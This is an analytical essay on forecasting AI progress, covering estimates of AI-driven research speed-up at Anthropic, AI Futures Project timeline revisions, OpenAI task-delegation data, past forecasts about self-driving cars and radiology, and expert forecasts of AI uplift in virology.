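Cotra first assumes that a model's capability depends on effective compute, the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to supply all the extra progress. If algorithms had been supplying half of the growth, their contribution must triple for total growth to double, from one half to one and a half times the old total. If they had been supplying two-thirds, their contribution must grow 2.5-fold. Cotra estimates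 a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain. The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use for hardware, investment and algorithms would give a slightly higher factor of 3.2.

The second assumption is about how research produces better algorithms. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, so faster thinking and coding alone won't speed up discovery in proportion. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, and gives labor and experiment compute equal weight, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of compute. With no extra compute for experiments, doubling the pace takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.

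Third, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so holding the new pace takes more labor each month than reaching it did. Hiring grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to supply the rest. After several months of this, Cotra raises her range of 4 to 9 to "maybe" 10. At 10, each researcher would have to get ten days of their own work done every day, which is more than a team of ten would manage, since a team loses time to coordination.

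The next table applies her first two steps, but not her third, to different values of the speed-up. It assumes that AI caused all of the speed-up and that algorithms had accounted for between half and two-thirds of progress.

| Overall progress relative to the earlier pace | Progress in algorithms | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
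| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 becomes a labor uplift of about 2 to 25. The exponent on labor in the second step matters nearly as much. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labor has to rise 21-fold if the exponent is 0.3, 6.3-fold if it is 0.5, and 3.7-fold if it is 0.7. Nobody has measured this exponent inside a leading AI company.

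Informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff give Cotra some support. Staff voted with emoji and said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and the way the questions were framed. METR's own research had also shown that people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

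More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

A tenfold uplift is hard to reach because if even a tenth of a researcher's work takes as long as it used to, the rest would have to take no time at all. Researchers can partly escape this limit by shifting toward work that AI speeds up. Still, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. Anyone who doubts the tenfold figure can run the calculation backward and conclude that AI's contribution to Anthropic's pace is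 closer to the 1.4 or 1.7 rows than to the 2 row.

### How one measurement moved the forecasts

The AI Futures Project publishes its timelines every few months, so readers can see how each new piece of evidence changed them. Its earlier updates focused on the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone because it must also decide what to work on. The April and August medians come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

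| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Lifland had given a 50% chance that the easier milestone would be reached by January 2030. Three months later, he expected the harder milestone to be reached in 2027. Before the METR report, his 80% range for the arrival of the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

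The April revision came mostly from time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three working years to one. This second change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

In August the group added a method based on coding uplift. It assumes that uplift minus one, which is zero when there is no speed-up, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

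With the doubling time and target held fixed, this calculation is very sensitive to the present uplift. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030. That figure comes from a METR study that METR thinks is biased downward, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The average of 4 from Anthropic's April staff survey gives September 2027. If coding uplift is at least as large as Cotra's estimate for research labor as a whole, it is now 10 or more, and the automated coder is due by about April 2027.

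The METR report was therefore bound to change the forecast substantially. Lifland and colleagues inferred from a doubled pace and an 80% share for AI that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

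Lifland and colleagues used several simple methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and self-reported labor uplift gave mid-2028. In the runs of their full model where AI's contribution reached 1.7 by November 2026, the median date was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required that AI's contribution had been only 1.2 in May. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

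The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of those data. If the company's speed-up came mainly from a one-time change in training, nearly all of them would give dates that are too early. Selecting runs is also risky when the model gave them a probability below 4%. Such a low probability may mean that the actual outcome is in the tail of the model's forecasts, in which case the surviving runs are a good guide, but it may equally mean that the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in their model and reached no firm conclusion.

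Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts the shorter timeline but is less confident about what follows. He asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating once AI does all the research, and breaks the process into three steps: better models provide more research labor, more labor produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The report convinced him that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. He learned little from it about the second, because a doubled pace rules out only the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, that extra labor barely helps. Compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

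### The record of *AI 2027*

The group's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. It described AI progress month by month through the end of 2027, with full automation of coding early that year and superintelligence by the end of it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%.

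The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on whether the comparison uses the model's central path or the published graph, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the February figure from about 65% to 75%, although Lifland and Kokotajlo trust that version less.

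At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would last from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and after adjusting for that, the February figure implied a transition from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI-driven speed-up of research at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario, although most other measures were behind. The speed-up matters most to the scenario's later stages, but it is also the least certain measure. In February, the same group had graded it as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The five-month lead is smaller than the group's revisions to its own estimates of the speed-up.

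### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI measures the work its researchers hand to AI. It reports that agents succeeded without human help on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23% in March. According to an earlier OpenAI post, from September, an AI classifier reads each session, estimates how long the task would take a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. The success rates exclude sessions with unclear outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

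Researchers nevertheless use these agents heavily. In mid-August OpenAI's research organization ran 3.1 agent workdays for each day of human labor, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices. Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day in November for the heaviest users. The agents write code, watch training runs and fix problems with the research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding office hours for technical help. High-level planning remains a tiny part of the agents' work.

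Naam takes these data to refute the fast forecasts. His ratios imply that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of real tasks only when the tasks take a human up to about 12 minutes, and Google's only up to about 9. A benchmark-based estimate for the best models on September 1 was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also gives a ratio of 33, which is a fairer comparison because it uses matching models. Most of the difference between the two ratios arises because the larger one compares OpenAI's agents with the leading models from any company.

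A gap also appears at the 50% level, where METR's horizons are more reliable. If success falls with task length at the rate METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tests was about 40 hours. If OpenAI's staff were using models of similar ability, the benchmark horizon is nearly 20 times the real-world one, a difference of a little over four doublings. This equals 15 months of progress at the latest rate METR measured.

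The growth in OpenAI's figures is harder to reconcile with Naam's view that real work is falling further behind. Going from 23% to 46% nearly triples the odds of success. Assuming the same slope, the horizon would have grown almost sixfold between March and the autumn, doubling about every three months, as fast as METR's benchmark trend. Naam found slower growth using the 80% horizon between June and October. The two results cover different months and success rates, so neither settles whether real work is falling further behind.

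One reply to Naam is that the mix of delegated tasks changes over time. Researchers choose what to hand over, and OpenAI reports that they have been delegating longer and higher-level work. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of open-ended ones, and routine tasks make up three-quarters of the total. The overall success rate is 50%. If agents then improve by ten points on both kinds while open-ended tasks grow to three-quarters of the total, the overall rate falls to 40%. The success rate can also overstate progress, because it rises as researchers learn which requests work and how to phrase them, even if the model hasn't improved.

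The pace of progress may also differ between companies. METR reports acceleration at Anthropic, while Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google. If nostalgebraist is right about the ECI trends, Anthropic's models are now improving faster than OpenAI's. Naam reasonably replies that Anthropic could publish comparable data but hasn't.

A third objection is that some tasks may be impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks a permission or the request makes no sense. This matters especially at high success rates. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's slope, its 80% horizon would shrink by a factor of ten, while its 50% horizon would shrink by less than half. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

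Judging by OpenAI's numbers, however, this effect appears small. Its 50% horizon of a little over two hours is about 11 times its 80% horizon of 12 minutes, and METR's tests gave almost the same ratio for Claude Opus 4.6. If 15% of tasks were impossible, the ratio should be above 50. These figures are rough, but they indicate that agents do worse on real work in general, not just on a few impossible requests.

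The OpenAI data and METR's finding can both be correct. Agents that reliably finish twelve-minute tasks, and half of two-hour tasks, could speed up a researcher who delegates dozens of tasks a day. That level of reliability is much harder to reconcile with a tenfold uplift, or with the expectation that a company will soon prefer its AI researchers to its human ones. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

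### Observations that would separate the two readings

The most useful test would be for a company to save several hundred delegated tasks, with their original files and instructions, and give the same ones to each new model. If success rose as quickly as METR's horizons, changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate would explain the slower growth that Naam found. If it rose much more slowly, forecasters would have to use a longer doubling time for real work. Having people attempt a sample of the tasks would show how many are impossible and whether the classifier's time estimates are accurate.

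Researchers can use the capability indexes to test what caused Anthropic's speed-up. Its AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year. If reasoning training explains the change, the AECI should keep rising at roughly that rate in 2027. If AI assistance explains it, the AECI should rise faster, and OpenAI and Google should see a second acceleration as their own researchers come to depend on agents. With only a few models a year and wide error bars, a small acceleration would take time to detect, but the AI Futures forecasts require a large one. Withholding the newest model from randomly chosen research teams would be a better test, but a company competing for the lead has little reason to slow any of its teams down.

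## Driving and radiology: forecasts that came too early

In mathematics, AI reached milestones decades before experts expected. In driving and radiology, well-informed people expected progress sooner than it came, and several of the dates they gave have now passed.

A forecast about a job can refer to any of three dates: when AI does as well as people on a fixed set of cases (parity on a test), when it does as well on the cases that come up at work (parity in practice), or when employers no longer need people for the job (replacement). Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, used the ordinary driving test to explain the gap between a test and practice to the US Congress. Learners who pass have shown basic skills but may not be safe drivers. An autonomous car could show the same skills without anyone knowing how safe it was.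 Google's car had already passed such a test in Nevada in 2012.

### Promises for 2017 to 2021

In August 2016, Ford promised to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reports that the company planned to start with ride-hailing and sell to consumers later. The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands* adds that Ford expected consumer sales before the end of the decade, and that other companies were also aiming for 2021.

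| Forecast | Promise | What existed on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Driverless ride-hailing by 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI began offering rides in Miami in December 2021, with safety drivers |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides by 2021 | Small pilot services with safety drivers |
| Tesla, October 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla had not made the trip |
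| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless ride service in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch that July |
| Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | No robotaxis; drivers had to supervise Tesla's software |

Tesla's cross-country trip would have been a test, since one successful drive would have fulfilled the forecast. Ford and General Motors promised self-driving cars in ordinary use. Lyft's forecast was close to one of replacement, because it would have left most of its drivers without work.

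One company, Waymo, did meet Ford's date. It began as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but the service was tiny. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives crash rates that imply Waymo's cars drove about 330,000 miles without a driver in 2021, about as far as 25 American motorists together drive in a year.

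### Why nobody could tell how close the cars were

The most visible measure of progress was the disengagement, an occasion when the test driver took over or the software gave up control. California made companies report these every year. Miles per disengagement was hard to extrapolate because companies differed in what they counted and where they drove. Apple's filing for 2018 worked out at roughly one disengagement per mile. Counting only those Apple considered important, as it had begun to do that July, gave about one per 2,000 miles. Most of that difference, which amounts to 11 doublings, came from the definition.

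A disengagement also hides the outcome that matters. When a test driver takes over, engineers have to reconstruct whether the car would have crashed.

Crashes are more definite, but serious ones are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses 2013 American rates of 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Human drivers therefore have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles and a death about every 92 million. A self-driving car could match their crash rate without matching their death rate, and checking the death rate takes about 174 times as much driving as checking the crash rate.

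The report calculates how much driving would be enough. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *F*, testers need a death-free run so long that a car with rate *F* would manage it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F*

With *F* at 1.09 per 100 million, *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google had 55 cars at the time, and between 2009 and 2015 they drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, less than half a percent of the required distance.

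The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers can take much longer. If its true death rate were 20% below the human rate, testers would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. For a 5% improvement, they would need 215 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars nearly 10,000 years. The human rate also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

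Good demonstrations and falling disengagement counts therefore weren't enough to tell whether a car was two years or ten years from being safe enough, though this did not make it inevitable that companies would be too optimistic. Rare failures also had large consequences. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to shut down both programs.

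### Ten years later

The evidence on safety is now much better, at least for Waymo. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is by the company's own researchers. It covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since used the same methods on 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, and reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had in the same areas. Its figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

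The insurance institute's study, still a preprint, independently supports these results. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes (95% interval 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo has almost reached RAND's 275 million miles, but it publishes deaths and serious injuries as one category, so those miles can't be assumed to be free of deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. Over the same distance, human drivers in the same places would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and none about a third of the time.

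The crash data also need a lot of cleaning before anyone can compare them with human records. Until June 2025, federal rules made companies report even trivial contact. The institute's researchers read the reports one by one and judged that 78% of the 736 they kept were too minor for a reasonable person to have called the police. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, describes further traps in the same files:

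- Waymo and Cruise recorded driverless operation under different codes. An analyst who selects only crashes with the operator listed as "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other.
- Towing is a poor sign of severity. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and the other party's vehicle in 159, because fleets collect any car that can't resume driving itself.
- Many driverless cars are empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. This accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes.

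Jang's comparison doesn't require mileage data, which most operators don't publish. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The comparison shows how driverless cars' crashes differ from people's, but not whether cars from companies other than Waymo crash less often than human drivers.

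The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't make a car as safe as a careful, sober person. The comparison also depends on where the cars drove. The institute's study left out interstates and freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver, and nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% above, based on two crashes. Waymo had arguably reached parity in practice by 2024, on city streets in a few places without much snow.

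The service has grown quickly since then. In September it operated in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, according to Waymo (2026, *From the road*), it opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, and it expanded again later that month (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California alone had 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, about 51,000 a day, although the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

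Replacing human drivers is much further off. From January 2025 to June 2026, Waymo's cars drove roughly 150 million miles a year, while Americans drive about 3 trillion. Waymo would need a little over 14 doublings to match that. It drove about 40 million miles in 2024, so its annual mileage has been doubling roughly every eight months, and the arrival formula gives a date of about 2035. That date assumes that Waymo can keep building cars, opening depots and winning permits at an exponential rate, including in places with heavy snow, though few physical businesses have grown exponentially for long.

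### Radiologists after 2016

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, made the best-known forecast about radiology at a Toronto conference in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

AI systems quickly matched radiologists on tests. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar et al., 2017) compared a Stanford neural network with four radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 420 chest X-rays. The network's F1 score, which is higher when a reader finds more of the true cases and raises fewer false alarms, was 0.435, while the radiologists averaged 0.387. In 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their system had outperformed each of six radiologists at reading mammograms.

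Results like these did not always carry over to other hospitals. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia and tested them on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse there. The team also found that a network could identify the hospital system an image came from almost perfectly. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so a network could raise its score by identifying the hospital instead of the disease. A test set drawn from the same hospitals as the training data would not reveal this.

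The strongest evidence from ordinary practice concerns AI working with radiologists. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI rated the risk in each mammogram, and one radiologist instead of the usual two then read most of the low-risk ones. The AI group had 44% fewer readings and 29% more cancers detected. One worry was that fewer readings would mean missing dangerous tumors. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so the new method was no worse, though a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

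Since 2022, European rules have allowed a program called ChestLink to report chest X-rays without a radiologist when it is highly confident that they are normal. In *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025), Datta and colleagues tested general-purpose models on 50 difficult scans. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. About two months later, the same group reported 51% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Scores that rise this fast are a poor guide to what models can do a year later. The exam also differs from everyday practice because its cases were chosen for their difficulty and each has one diagnosis to find.

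Demand for radiologists has grown. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American residency programs had offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology that year. Radiologists' average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. At the Mayo Clinic, according to *The New York Times*, the number of radiologists had risen 55% since Hinton's forecast.

One reason is that reading images is only part of the job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest on tasks such as talking with patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI cut reading time by 44%, the same percentage by which it cut the number of readings in MASAI, it would save about 16% of a radiologist's working time. A 19% rise in work would cancel the saving. Even if reading took no time at all, the same staff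 could handle only about 1.6 times as much work. These figures are rough, since screening mammograms are unusually quick to read, but they show why AI could do well at the central task without greatly reducing the number of radiologists.

Hinton told the *Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Yet his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if he was predicting that AI would replace them. His prediction was right within a year or so if it is read as a forecast about tests on particular diseases.

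### Would general models have changed the outcome?

| | Driving | Radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Parity on a test | 2012, on Nevada's driving test | 2017, for pneumonia on 420 X-rays |
| Parity in practice | By 2024, for Waymo on some city streets | For some narrow tasks, usually with a radiologist involved |
| Replacement of the worker | Not yet | Not yet, and hiring has grown |

These cases can't show how often forecasts come too early, because both are famous for forecasts that did. Another objection is that the systems of 2016 were too different from today's for the delays to be informative. CheXNet could look for only a short list of conditions and, unlike a general model, could not read a patient's history or discuss a doubtful finding. A general model may also avoid some of the mistakes that come from training on a few hospitals' images, because its training covers much more.

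This is a good objection to forecasting from the past delay between test and practice. There is no reason for a general model to need the eight to twelve years that passed between Nevada's driving test and Waymo's results. The objection also weakens the argument from the other 64% of a radiologist's time, since a model that writes reports and answers doctors' questions could take over some of that work.

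Faster AI progress helps less with proving that a system is safe enough. RAND's formula uses only a failure rate and a level of confidence, so it applies to any kind of AI. A better system will fail less often, but because serious failures are rare, showing that it has fewer of them than a person still takes a large number of cases. Those cases can now accumulate faster. At Waymo's recent pace, driving 275 million miles takes less than two years, compared with 12.5 years for RAND's hundred cars. Software that reads scans could spread faster than cars, because a hospital can install it without building anything.

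Even after researchers have collected their cases, the outcomes can take years to appear. A crash is visible at once, but a missed tumor may go unnoticed for years. The MASAI team finished enrolling women in December 2022, then had to wait two years to see which of them developed cancer between screenings. A more capable model might have produced better results, but it would not have shortened the wait.

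## Virology: when experts misjudged the present

Forecasters who are right about the pace of AI progress can still be off by years if they misjudge what AI can already do. This happened in virology, where the worry is that AI could help people with little training make a biological weapon.

### A milestone expected after 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey about large language models (LLMs). The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people. They then revised the estimate for 13 scenarios in which AI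 had gained some new capability by early 2026, and forecast when such capabilities would arrive.

In one scenario, AI outperformed the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, to compare AI with teams of virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 model, available in April 2025, had already reached that level. AI could probably already answer long questions about biological threats, a second capability in the forecasts.

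The institute notes that some of the capabilities arrived in the months after the survey, so respondents may have been right that no model had passed the test on the day they answered, but they were wrong about how close the models were. Suppose they expected to wait five years and the wait was six months. If they had judged the models' current abilities correctly, progress must have been ten times faster than they assumed. The shortest doubling time METR has measured for software tasks implies progress only about 2.4 times as fast as its first estimate did. More likely, respondents didn't know how good the models of the day were.

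In the arrival formula, an error in the rate changes the length of the wait but can't reduce it to zero. If a forecaster thinks three doublings remain, at 20 months each, the forecast is 60 months, and the actual wait is 30 if progress is twice as fast. But if AI is already eight times better than the forecaster believes, the wait is zero at any doubling time. A forecaster who is wrong only about the rate therefore still has some months to notice and prepare, which may not be true of one who is wrong about the level.

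The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the VCT. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the minimum to count, this is an increase from 300 to 1,500 expected deaths a year. Since AI had already matched the top team, the experts should apparently have raised their estimate to about 1.5%. Yet when the institute surveyed a different group later in 2025, about a slightly broader class of outbreak, the median was again 0.3%. Either that group didn't know about the VCT result or, more likely, people take a test score less seriously after a model achieves it than they expected to beforehand.

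Respondents thought safeguards could remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if safeguards were also in place. The lower estimate assumes strong safeguards. AI companies would have to defend their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and keep the models' weights private, and the law would require companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that open models are improving rapidly and that anyone can adapt one in private, beyond the reach of a company's safeguards or any regulator.

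### What the test compares

The VCT's developers wrote its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). Many questions came from problems the virologists had met in their own experiments, and many include images. The developers chose questions that are hard to answer with a web search. Each expert answered only questions from their own subfield that they hadn't helped to write or review. GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts, OpenAI's o1 better than 89%, and o3 better than 95%. The improvement from o1 to o3 was small, which is another reason to think that the survey's respondents misjudged how capable models already were rather than how fast they were improving.

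Experts with internet access averaged 22.1%, while *AI and Biological Risk* gives o3's score as 43.8%. The model outscored almost every expert but still got more than half of the questions wrong. A beginner who relied on it might miss mistakes that a virologist would catch.

Developers don't always use the whole test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) starts from a 279-question version, leaves out the 172 questions that require images, and reports results on the remaining 107. It describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

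Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider the VCT more informative than other common biology benchmarks. They still think a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not help anyone in a laboratory. Written questions don't measure manual skill, which people learn mostly by practice, or whether someone can get access to a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg add that skeptics may exaggerate the importance of manual skill, since virologists don't generally treat it as a bigger obstacle than the others.

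AI Frontiers gave a more alarming assessment. It argued that publicly available models raise the risk by orders of magnitude, because expertise once limited to a few hundred people at top virology programs could now reach hundreds of millions. This estimate assumes that people who can ask a model for help gain something close to an expert's ability.

### Trials in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of that assumption for the nonprofit Active Site. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for stages of making a virus, and assessors who didn't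 know which group a sample came from judged the results.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. People with AI got further on most of the intermediate steps. When the team pooled all the tasks after the trial, AI appeared to make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

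The trial is good evidence against a tenfold effect, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a twofold one. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts for success on all three core tasks.

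| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time, experts overestimated how much AI helped beginners with lab work, whereas in the earlier survey they had underestimated its performance on a written test. Both times, they were judging AI that already existed.

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual percentages, but the ratio of their two medians implies an uplift of 1.3, close to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.4. For all respondents the ratio is 2.25. The virologists' main mistake was apparently to overestimate how well beginners do without AI, perhaps because the work has become easy for them. With only 17 virologists, this is suggestive at best.

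Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents expected AI users' success rate in the same trial to be 7% with 2026 models and only 11% in 2030.

Those forecasts may rely too heavily on the models of 2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. It focuses on one task that begins with planning on a computer, where AI should be most useful. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as passing an early planning step, but the reanalysis found that only 29 went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41%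 of the 29.

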